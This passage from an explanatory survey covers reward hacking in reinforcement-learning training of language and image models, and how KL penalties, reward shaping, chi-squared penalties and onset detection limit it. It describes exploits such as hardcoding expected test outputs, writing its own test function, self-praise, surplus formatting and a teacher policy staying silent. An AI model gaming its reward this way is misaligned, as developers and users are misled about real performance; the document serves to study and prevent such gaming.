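Gradient regularisation did best in every row, and its margin was widest with the judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was also given the correct answer. Without a penalty, the smaller policy learned to exploit the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient grew larger as this began, which supports the idea of a narrow peak.

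The comparison is fairest for the learned reward model, where the researchers searched for the best strength of each method. In the mathematics runs, they did not tune beta, and they trained the gradient-regularised models at a higher learning rate than the others. They also put the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, and the experiments by Shah and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that this lowers accuracy.

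With the rule-based reward, the unpenalised model concentrated on formatting, which could earn up to 3 points, while a correct answer earned at most 2. On a harder mathematics benchmark, an unpenalised model improved for 250 steps, but its accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions then fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on those questions rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. The paper treats both the focus on formatting and the drop in accuracy as gaming. The focus on formatting fits the definition used here, because formatting is no substitute for a correct answer. It is doubtful that the drop in accuracy does, since getting worse at hard questions doesn't exploit any error in the reward.

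### Why resets can give a better true reward

The same paper tested reference resets on Reddit summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. Compared with a fixed reference and a tuned beta, resets raised the win rate from 62% to 78% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 54% to 70% for the smallest Qwen model. Resets did not raise the win rate for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

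Runs with and without resets reached a similar proxy reward, but runs with resets had a clearly higher gold score. This goes against a simple reading of Gao and colleagues, in which the true reward depends only on how far the policy has moved. Within each round, the gradient norm rose at first, then fell once the proxy reward had levelled off. As the norm fell, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current outputs. The benefit therefore seems to come from continuing to train after the proxy reward stops rising, which takes many more steps.

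However, resets were not reliably better than a fixed reference. With the learned reward model in the table above, the two larger policies had slightly lower win rates with resets than with an ordinary KL penalty.

The researchers acknowledge several limits of their explanation:

- The mathematics assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, and text has neither.
- It assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards, but a single changed digit can make a solution wrong.
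- A proxy can have a broad peak in the wrong place. Gradient regularisation could then cause gaming, and a short gradient would give false reassurance.

They did not see the last problem in their experiments, which used policies of at most 3 billion parameters.

### Penalising only suspicious outputs

Another approach is to apply the KL penalty selectively, as *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does for image generators. In one task the proxy reward checked whether an image contained the requested text, and in another whether it showed the requested objects in the right number and arrangement. Without a penalty, the model produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds that still passed the check.

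GARDO looks for images that score highly only on the proxy. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that the image outscores on the proxy, then subtracts the average share that the image outscores on two other reward models. It applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images with the largest differences. It also resets the reference model at intervals and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest.

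HPSv3 is a learned measure of human preference that played no part in the training:

| Method | Text task, proxy | Text task, HPSv3 | Object task, proxy | Object task, HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The ordinary penalty preserved quality here but gave a lower proxy reward after the same number of steps. GARDO matched the proxy reward of training without a penalty and did much less damage to quality, although quality on the object task still fell below the original model's. Part of GARDO's advantage came from the weight on variety. Without that weight, the HPSv3 score was 9.22 on the text task and 8.61 on the object task.

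The main limitation of the selective penalty, according to He and colleagues, is that it depends on the other reward models. If those models share the proxy's error, an exploit of that error will outscore the batch on all of them, so the method will not penalise it.

### Flattening the top of the reward scale

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, change the reward instead of the penalty. They found that win rates tended to fall once the proxy reward passed a certain level, and concluded that training should reward large scores less. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), replaces the proxy reward $r$ with

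$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}},$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The result lies between 0 and 1. It rises fastest where the two scores are equal and flattens as $r$ grows. It also equals the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new response to the reference response.

The three-answer example from the section on KL penalties shows what this does. The ordinary answer, the good one and the exploit score 0, 1 and 3. With the ordinary answer as the reference response, PAR turns these scores into 0.50, 0.73 and 0.95, so the exploit's lead over the good answer shrinks much more than the good answer's lead over the ordinary one. To compare the two rewards fairly, choose beta in each case so that training favours the good answer over the ordinary one equally strongly:

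| Reward | Beta | Ordinary | Good | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 10% | 31% | 59% |
| PAR | 0.116 | 21% | 64% | 15% |

However, the exploit still scores highest, so it takes over if beta becomes small enough. Fu and colleagues also regard gaming as unavoidable in sufficiently long training, but they claim that PAR lengthens the period in which a developer can safely stop. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and report that PAR beat every competing method by at least 5 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and remained robust after two passes through the data. Simply clipping or rescaling the rewards did not prevent win rates from falling.

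### The case for keeping the penalty

The researchers who proposed each of these alternatives were testing their own method, and their results also show what happens without a penalty. The clearest case is the larger model trained against a judge, which collapsed without a penalty but improved with one. Fu and colleagues found that raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and raised the win rate. In the image experiments, the ordinary penalty gave the best HPSv3 scores of any method in the table.

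The penalty can also do more than stop training early. In the runs with a learned reward model, the researchers tracked win rates during training and used them to stop each run early. The 3-billion-parameter model still had a higher win rate with a KL penalty (52.8%) than without one (44.2%). If the penalty had only determined when to stop, early stopping should have removed most of this difference. The researchers tuned the penalty's strength, which gave it some advantage, but the result suggests that the finding of Gao and colleagues doesn't hold in every set-up.

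Even a penalty that only delays gaming gives developers time to retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated how much such retraining would help. If $k$ successive reward models each cover an equal share of the distance $d$, the formula for reinforcement learning becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d + b \ln k).$$

In the worked example, a policy that moves 100 nats against a single reward model ends with a gold score of 0.39. With four successive reward models, each covering a quarter of the distance $d$ (about 6 nats), the score would be 3.2. This calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

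## How can a model that has barely moved still be gaming its reward?

A policy can stay close to the reference model in KL divergence and still game its reward, because KL divergence depends on how probable the reference model made a response, which is a poor guide to the response's quality. This can happen when the exploit was already fairly likely, when a very rare exploit earns an enormous reward, or when the reference model poorly represents the behaviour people trust. Other measures of distance partly address this problem, but they need assumptions that are hard to check.

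### What an exploit costs

Suppose a coding model solves a problem honestly in 1% of its attempts, and in another 1% writes a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Both kinds of program pass the tests. A policy that always solves the problem honestly and a policy that always cheats are then equally far from the reference model, at 4.6 nats. On a harder problem, the honest solution might appear in only 0.1% of attempts. The always-honest policy would then be 6.9 nats away, while the always-cheating policy would still be 4.6 nats away, and the best policy under a KL penalty would cheat ten times as often as it solved the problem honestly.

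The exploit can also be nearly invisible in a per-token average. Say the program has 2,000 tokens and the policy chooses to cheat at one early token, such as the first word of a comment announcing a lookup table. After that, the policy can write exactly what the reference model would have written after the same comment, so the remaining tokens add no divergence. The average is 4.6/2,000, or 0.0023 nats per token. A policy that solves the problem honestly but words everything slightly differently, at 0.01 nats per token, would diverge by 20 nats over the whole program, so a developer who watches only the average would worry more about the honest policy. Logging the largest divergence at any single token would reveal the decision to cheat, but an honest change of approach can produce the same spike.

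### Rare errors of enormous size

In the coding example, the policy had to cheat often to gain from it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that a policy can gain without cheating often if the proxy reward occasionally contains huge errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Their result depends on the *tail* of the reward's distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of exceeding a value $x$ shrinks as $x$ grows. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if this probability shrinks more slowly than every exponential curve. Here "light-tailed" covers all other cases, including both the bell curve and the exponential distribution. For a language model whose reward depends only on the finished text, they prove the following:

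- If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target $M$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, some policy has an average proxy reward above $M$ and a KL divergence below $\epsilon$.
- If a reward is light-tailed, a limit on KL also limits its average, and the average returns to the reference model's as the divergence goes to zero.

Together these imply that if the true reward is light-tailed and the errors are heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can go to infinity while the true reward ends up no higher than it started.

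For an example, let the probability that a response's error exceeds $t$ be $1/t^2$, for $t$ of at least 1. Errors above one million then have a probability of $10^{-12}$. A new policy raises this to 0.0001 and leaves everything else in proportion. Each of these responses adds more than one million to the proxy reward, so the average rises by at least 100. (The exact figure is about 200, because errors above one million average two million under this formula.) The divergence is

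$$0.0001 \ln\frac{0.0001}{10^{-12}} + 0.9999 \ln\frac{0.9999}{1 - 10^{-12}} \approx 0.0017 \text{ nats}.$$

Going further into the tail makes the same gain cheaper:

| Errors above | New probability | Increase in average proxy reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | about 200 | 0.13 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | about 200 | 0.0017 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | about 200 | 0.00002 |

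If the errors had followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0017 nats could have raised their average by at most 0.06. In the second row, 9,999 of every 10,000 responses are unchanged. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, its average has changed by at most 0.0001, so almost all of the rise in the proxy reward is error.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the second row, the reference model would need about a trillion attempts to produce one of these responses, so an algorithm that learns from its own samples would practically never see one. Kwa and colleagues also point out that other policies can have a high penalised reward. With a fixed beta, they think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, which might allow the true reward to grow too. They are more pessimistic about a cap on KL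 or an adaptive beta that aims at a fixed divergence. Under a cap, a policy has to divide the allowed divergence between better answers and exploits. Once the exploits receive enormous rewards, giving up quality to make them more extreme increases the reward more than cheating less often does.

The argument doesn't apply to bounded rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain from a divergence of 0.0017 nats to about 0.03. This limit applies to pass-or-fail verifiers and to the flattened reward of Fu and colleagues. Each response's reward has to be bounded, though. Flattening only the average reward makes the problem worse, because a policy can then get nearly all the available reward from a few extreme responses and reduce its penalty by otherwise matching the reference model. Bounding can also introduce errors when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For instance,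 a trading agent with clipped profits would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model. Pythia's scores on random text and Starling's on Llama's texts looked roughly like bell curves. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, but random tokens are much less like a real policy's output than Llama's texts are.

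Random samples can miss a rare extreme, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed for attacking language models. The best sequence they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would require a divergence of 13.35 nats, but would raise the average reward by only about 0.026. Choosing the best of many ordinary responses gives a far larger gain for the same divergence.

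These results suggest that heavy tails were not a problem in those two models. They don't show whether the same is true of current models, since the two tested are small and date from 2023 or earlier, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. The researchers also measured the tail of the whole proxy reward, and a light tail there usually, but not always, means light-tailed errors.

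Light tails don't make a proxy safe either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and *independent* of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then reducing beta towards zero raises the true reward without limit. Gao and colleagues observed the opposite in their overoptimisation experiments, probably because errors depend on quality.

One of their examples shows how little dependence is needed. Let true quality follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exactly right about responses more than one standard deviation from the mean. For the mediocre ones in between, it adds an error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The proxy is therefore correct on average at every level of quality. Even so, keeping only responses with a high proxy score gives this:

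| Minimum proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.34 |

At a minimum of 3, nearly all the surviving responses are mediocre ones with lucky errors. (For extreme selection the average tends to 1, and not to 0 as the paper has it, but it never follows the proxy upwards.)

### When the reference model is itself an imitation

The reference model, which people usually trust because it learned from human text, only approximates the people who wrote that text. A policy can therefore be close to the reference model while behaving nothing like those people.

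Suppose that people never do a certain thing and the imitator does it 0.1% of the time. KL(people ‖ imitator), which imitation training minimises, is then only 0.001 nats, so the imitator is an excellent copy by that measure. A policy that always does this thing has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the people. A KL budget of 7 nats from the imitator therefore permits the policy, although any finite budget would rule it out if the developer could measure divergence from the people themselves.

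Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that even an ideal imitator would have this fault. Their ideal is Bayesian. It considers every computer program that might describe the demonstrator's behaviour, gives shorter programs more weight at the start, and updates the weights as it sees more behaviour. Take two of these programs:

1. The demonstrator behaves as usual in all situations.
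2. The demonstrator behaves as usual until some event happens for the first time, and then does whatever maximises the reward.

If the event has never happened, both programs have predicted all the data equally well, so the data hasn't changed their relative weight, which depends only on how much longer the second program is. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the second program has about one millionth of the first one's weight. A policy can therefore switch to the reward-maximising behaviour with a total divergence of about 14 nats, however long it then continues.

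More data helps very little. It makes the simplest event that hasn't happened yet harder to describe, so the model has to move further to make the switch. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of this event grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

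Replacing KL with total variation would be worse. Under a total-variation limit of 0.05, up to 5% of a policy's outputs could be ones the reference never produces, whereas a finite KL limit at least rules out such outputs.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also tested a real language model. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, played the student in a conversation. A trained policy played the teacher and earned a reward when a separate classifier judged the student's reply positive in tone. The reference model was also Mixtral, without further training. An episode lasted 256 tokens.

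The researchers first tried an ordinary per-token KL penalty. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and with a heavier penalty the policy learned nothing. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a set divergence per episode, and trained policies with limits of 10 and 20 nats.

The policies learned to stay silent. If the teacher wrote nothing, the student usually wrote nothing back, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher was silent through most of the conversation and switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty turns. With 10 nats, it did this only part of the time. Both policies used most of their budget in the first few turns, because once the transcript contained several silences, Mixtral itself was likely to produce further ones. Making the conversation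 longer under the same budget lowered the divergence per token, but silence stayed just as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20.

In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5 chose the untrained model's transcript over the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time.

The experiment confirms that a policy can lastingly change its behaviour by incurring a single early penalty for departing from the base model, but it supports the Bayesian explanation less strongly. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 (about $e^{10}$) real conversations contains such a silent teacher, and they infer that Mixtral overestimates the probability of silence, but they had no way to count. Language models also tend to continue any pattern in their context, which could explain the result without the theory about unfamiliar events. The theory also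 predicts that reward-maximising behaviour incurs little penalty *because* it has a short description. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test this, and silence is simple for other reasons.

One proposed remedy is a pessimistic reference model. It considers every explanation of the demonstrator's behavior that is still reasonably probable, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one explanation gives A 90% and B 10%, and another gives A 80% and B 20%, the pessimistic reference gives A 80% and B 10%. It asks a person for help the remaining 10% of the time.

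If the true explanation is among those it keeps, the pessimistic reference never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, so every policy within a KL budget of the reference is also within that budget of the demonstrator. With a low enough threshold for keeping explanations, the true one is kept with high probability. Requests for help also become rare over time. However, nobody can compute this reference for a real language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic. They also expect the method to hold back abilities beyond those of the demonstrators.

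### A distance that grows faster for rare responses

KL charges for the *logarithm* of how much more probable a response has become. The *chi-squared divergence* charges for the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{ref}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{new}}\left[\frac{\text{new}(y)}{\text{ref}(y)}\right] - 1.$$

The difference is small for common responses and enormous for rare ones:

| Change in a response's probability | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
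|---|---|---|
| 50% to 100% | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.1% to 50% | 2.76 | 249 |
| 0.0001% to 50% | 6.2 | 250,000 |

In the heavy-tailed example, all three policies have a chi-squared divergence of about 10,000, so going further into the tail no longer reduces the divergence that the exploit requires.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give a reason why this is the right quantity for a learned reward model. Developers train and check such a model on the reference model's outputs. If its root-mean-square error there is $e$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its average error on a new policy's outputs:

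$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}|\text{error}| = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\frac{\text{new}}{\text{ref}}\,|\text{error}|\right] \le e\,\sqrt{1 + \chi^2(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{ref})}.$$

Suppose the reward model is wrong by 0.32 on 0.1% of responses and right on the rest. Its root-mean-square error is 0.01, which looks excellent. But a policy that gives the misjudged responses half the time has an average error of 0.16, the maximum the formula allows for a chi-squared divergence of 249.

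The χPO algorithm changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's with the ratio plus its logarithm. This corresponds to penalizing both the KL and chi-squared divergences. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a beta of 0.05, the optimum under a KL penalty alone can make a response up to 485 million times as probable as it was under the reference model. Under the combined penalty, the limit is around 20 times.

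Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of χPO with a safe response worth 0.5 and two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The preference data happen to contain neither rare response, and the reward model swaps their values. Suppose the reference model gives the safe response half the time and each rare response 0.05% of the time, and the rest of its outputs are worth nothing. With a beta of 0.072, DPO's formula gives the safe response and the overrated one 50% each, for an average true reward of 0.25. χPO gives the safe response 99%, for an average of 0.49. Increasing beta to 0.15 would raise DPO's average to 0.47, so in an example of this size the main benefit of χPO is that it still works well when beta is too small.

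The formal guarantee is that χPO does almost as well as any policy that the data cover adequately. The shortfall shrinks with $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $C$ is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of the policy in question from the reference model. For DPO, the corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that the network could represent. The guarantee for χPO needs several assumptions:

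- The true reward has a limited range, and people's preferences between two responses depend only on the difference in their rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can offer a guarantee of this kind for preferences in general.
- The network can represent the optimal policy, and the rewards implied by its probabilities stay within a known range.
- The developer sets beta to suit the policy used for comparison, which depends on quantities nobody knows in advance.

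In the experiment, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared the results with a baseline. The figures are win rates averaged over three runs:

| Beta | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
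| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At the usual settings, in the first row, the two methods are practically equal. χPO's advantage appears when training goes on too long or beta is too small. Part of that advantage could come from a stronger penalty, because the same beta restrains the policy more under χPO, which stayed closer to the reference model even when measured by KL. χPO still deteriorated after four passes with the larger beta.

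### Penalising where the policy ends up

When an agent acts over many steps, small changes in its actions can add up to a very different situation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy gives only slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

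They therefore penalise divergence between *occupancy measures*. An occupancy measure is the share of time a policy spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps counting for less. This makes no difference in single-turn chat, where the whole response counts as one action, but it matters for agents that use tools or talk over many turns.

Their theory starts from what makes a proxy reasonable in the first place. They require it to have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the situations and actions of the reference policy. Gaming then means that optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's, which is a narrower definition than the one used so far. Measure each reward in its own standard deviations under the reference policy. If $\Delta$ stands for the new policy's gain over the reference policy, they prove that

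$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ is the divergence between the occupancy measures. The proof splits the proxy into $r$ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder, whose average can change by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$.

With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, a policy that gains one standard deviation on the proxy must gain at least half a standard deviation in true reward. If the divergence is 4 instead, that lower bound falls to −0.25, which no longer rules out a loss. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this theory, notes that the penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference when the correlation is weaker. The recommended penalty weight is proportional to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9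 and 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5.

To use the bound, a developer has to know the correlation, which requires some measurement of the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. The policy must also avoid situations that the reference policy never reaches. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find any improvement, but if the bound's right-hand side is positive, the true reward has gone up. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give such a guarantee in general.

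An algorithm can't calculate occupancy measures directly. The researchers trained a second network to tell the new policy's situations and actions from the reference policy's, and estimated the divergence from its outputs. They compared the penalties on five tasks:

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
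| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes (toy task) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chat responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The figures are median true rewards over five runs. Every policy trained without a penalty did much worse than the reference policy. In traffic control, for instance, the proxy was average speed, and the unpenalised policy raised it by blocking motorway entrances so that cars already on the motorway could move freely. The occupancy penalty beat the KL penalty on actions in the first four tasks, by a wide margin for insulin. The difference for chat is within the variation between runs.

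For each penalty, the table shows the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer normally couldn't identify. Chi-squared was not always the better divergence. When the penalty covered situations but not actions, KL did slightly better in the pandemic task (−10.24 compared with −10.68), and chi-squared barely improved on the reference policy in traffic control.

### Distance matters less than direction

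Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, examines what distance alone can establish about a policy's *proxy gap*, which is its average proxy reward minus its average true reward. If some function of the distance limits the gap for every policy, then policies within a given distance have a gap no larger than the function's value there. This conclusion follows directly from the assumption, and the developer still has to find such a function for a real scorer.

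A weaker version needs only bounded errors. If the errors of all responses lie in a range of width $M$, then

$$|\text{gap}_{\text{new}} - \text{gap}_{\text{ref}}| \le M\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{ref})}.$$

This is the ceiling on improvement from an earlier section, applied to the error instead of the reward. It limits how much the gap can grow but doesn't remove any gap the reference model already had.

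Wahi's counterexample shows why a larger distance needn't mean more gaming. Three responses are all worthless, but the proxy gives the second one a reward of 1:

| Policy | Probabilities | KL from reference (nats) | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0.33 |
| Farther | 70%, 15%, 15% | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Nearer | 33%, 40%, 27% | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The policy that moved less moved towards the error, while the other moved away from it. Nothing gets worse in this example because the true reward is zero throughout.

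A second calculation by Wahi does include losses. It uses five possible responses with different true rewards, which average 0.31 under the reference model, and training follows the optimum as the KL penalty shrinks. With a proxy that overrates two rare, low-quality responses, the true reward rises to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40, the familiar pattern of overoptimisation. A second proxy overrates a worthless response that already makes up half of the outputs. The true reward then falls from the start, so no distance from the reference model is small enough to be safe.

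The correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues use distinguishes the two cases. On the reference model's outputs, the first proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.93 and the second's is −0.43, so their theorem would not apply to the second. A developer can look for this kind of error before training by checking the proxy against a stronger measure on ordinary outputs.

### How much safety does a good starting model supply?

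In informal discussions of AI safety, optimists observe that game-playing systems of the 2010s often found bizarre ways to score points, and that language models seemed to do so less. One explanation is that newer training methods change the probabilities of actions gradually and mostly reinforce strategies that have already worked for the model, so it would rarely start using a strategy unlike anything it has tried. But language models are also larger and learn from human text, and either difference could also explain this.

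Sceptics reply that a KL penalty mainly keeps individual sentences natural. It stops a model from producing gibberish but does little to constrain the plan that the sentences carry out, so a model could argue fluently and at length for an outrageous exploit.

The two sides are partly talking about different exploits. The optimists are right that training that learns from samples is practically unable to reach a response that the reference model produces once in a trillion attempts. The sceptics are right about exploits that the reference model would produce occasionally, and about those it would be likely to continue once they have begun, like the teacher's silence. Some optimists also concede that they would rather limit changes in outcomes than changes in actions, since the two can differ greatly, as in the insulin example.

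## Does a sudden rise in reward during training mean gaming?

A sudden rise in the proxy reward is some evidence of gaming, but without other evidence, honest learning is often still the more likely explanation. Gaming can also spread so slowly that the reward never jumps. To tell gaming from honest learning, a developer needs information about correctness that the reward doesn't contain, which they can get by checking a small random sample of responses.

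### How much a jump should count

A sudden jump in reward is evidence of gaming only to the extent that gaming produces jumps more often than honest learning does. Suppose 5% of updates increase gaming, and the reward jumps in 40% of those and 4% of the others. Out of 10,000 updates, 500 increase gaming, and 200 of those show a jump. Of the other 9,500, 380 show one. Gaming therefore accounts for 200 of the 580 jumps, or about 34%.

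The result depends heavily on the assumed rates:

| Updates that are gamed | Jumps among gamed updates | Jumps among honest updates | Probability of gaming after a jump | Probability of gaming without a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 4% | 34% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 40% | 20% | 9.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.5% | 40% | 4% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 40% | 4% | 91% | 38% |

Reward can rise suddenly without gaming. A model may learn the answer format that a checker requires, which accounted for part of the gain on logic puzzles in Nvidia's long training run. It may also find a method that works on many problems, or the developer may have changed the data or the length limit. Where such events are common, the second row is more realistic than the first.

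A smooth reward curve is weak evidence against gaming, as the last column shows. In the first row, it lowers the probability of gaming only from 5% to 3.2%, because most gamed updates in the example don't cause a jump. None of the studies described below measured both jump rates, so a developer has to estimate them from earlier runs in which somebody checked the outputs.

### Abrupt changes in larger agents

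The idea that gaming arrives suddenly comes in large part from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents of different sizes on simulated traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, using nine faulty proxy rewards. In five of the nine cases, larger agents earned a lower true reward. In four of those five, the fall was abrupt and came with a new strategy. For example, when the proxy was average speed, only the larger traffic agents learned to keep cars from merging onto the motorway, the exploit described in the previous section.

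These jumps appeared between separately trained agents of different sizes, not between successive steps of one run. They show that a small increase in capability can change which strategy scores best, but not what a training curve looks like when this happens. The study also counted an abrupt change only where the true reward fell, so it doesn't measure how often a jump reflects real improvement. In the fifth case, insulin dosing, the true reward fell without any abrupt change.

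### When gaming becomes common in language models

Two studies from 2026 track gaming step by step during training. Both define a *gaming onset*, the training step at which gaming becomes common, but with different thresholds.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which a language model judges responses against a written list of criteria. Wang and colleagues built an environment called CHERRL, in which the judging has a known fault. One judge gives an ordinary score, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response has a particular feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a set layout. The sum is the proxy reward, and the ordinary score stands in for the true reward.

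They placed the onset at the first step where two smoothed measures both passed a threshold: the average gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring responses with the rewarded feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the onset step that came up most often. The gap is 0.5 times the share of all responses that earn the bonus, so both measures track how common the feature is and can pass their thresholds even if the ordinary score doesn't fall.

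The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions:

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Gaming onset (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 |
| Instructions | Set layout | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 |

No gaming emerged in the other two combinations, which paired blessings with instructions and the set layout with health questions. Within each dataset, gaming began earlier when the feature had appeared more often in good responses than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that training then reinforces the feature together with the behaviour that deserves the reward. If so, early gaming can accompany real improvement, which makes the gaming harder to spot. With only six runs,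 this pattern is plausible but not established.

The feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the set layout, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, regardless of the size of the bonus. When asked directly to use this layout, the model did so only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. An exploit that is hard to carry out can therefore produce a gradual curve that looks like steady learning.

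The damage also varied. On a health benchmark, the original model scored 42.8 and a model trained without the faulty bonus scored 47.4. The model that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1. The model that learned to add blessings scored 43.2, slightly above the original but without most of the improvement seen when training without the bonus.

### Predicting the onset

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, asked whether a developer could predict the onset of gaming before training starts. They recorded 325 runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems. Most runs contained a loophole that let the model write its own test function, and the rest let it pass by handling only the examples shown in the prompt. They defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses were gamed.

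The initial gaming rate did not determine the onset. Some models that gamed more often before training took much longer to reach the threshold than others that had hardly gamed at all. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per prompt all affected when a run reached the threshold, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times. More responses per prompt led to an earlier onset, presumably because the model found the exploit sooner. Most runs included a KL penalty, with a default beta of 0.001, but gaming still came to dominate many of them.

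SimHack simulates training without modelling the network's weights. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of a correct response, a gamed one and anything else. At each step it draws responses from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities for all prompts according to which responses earned an above-average reward. It learns from a few real runs how strong these effects are, including how much gaming on one prompt encourages gaming on others.

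After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, the researchers used it to predict the median onset for eight training recipes with the larger model. The average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% when they estimated the median from five real runs of the same recipe. The predicted and actual rankings of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85. One recipe had zero error under both methods, probably because its runs never reached the threshold and so all received the final step as their onset. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error would be 12.9%.

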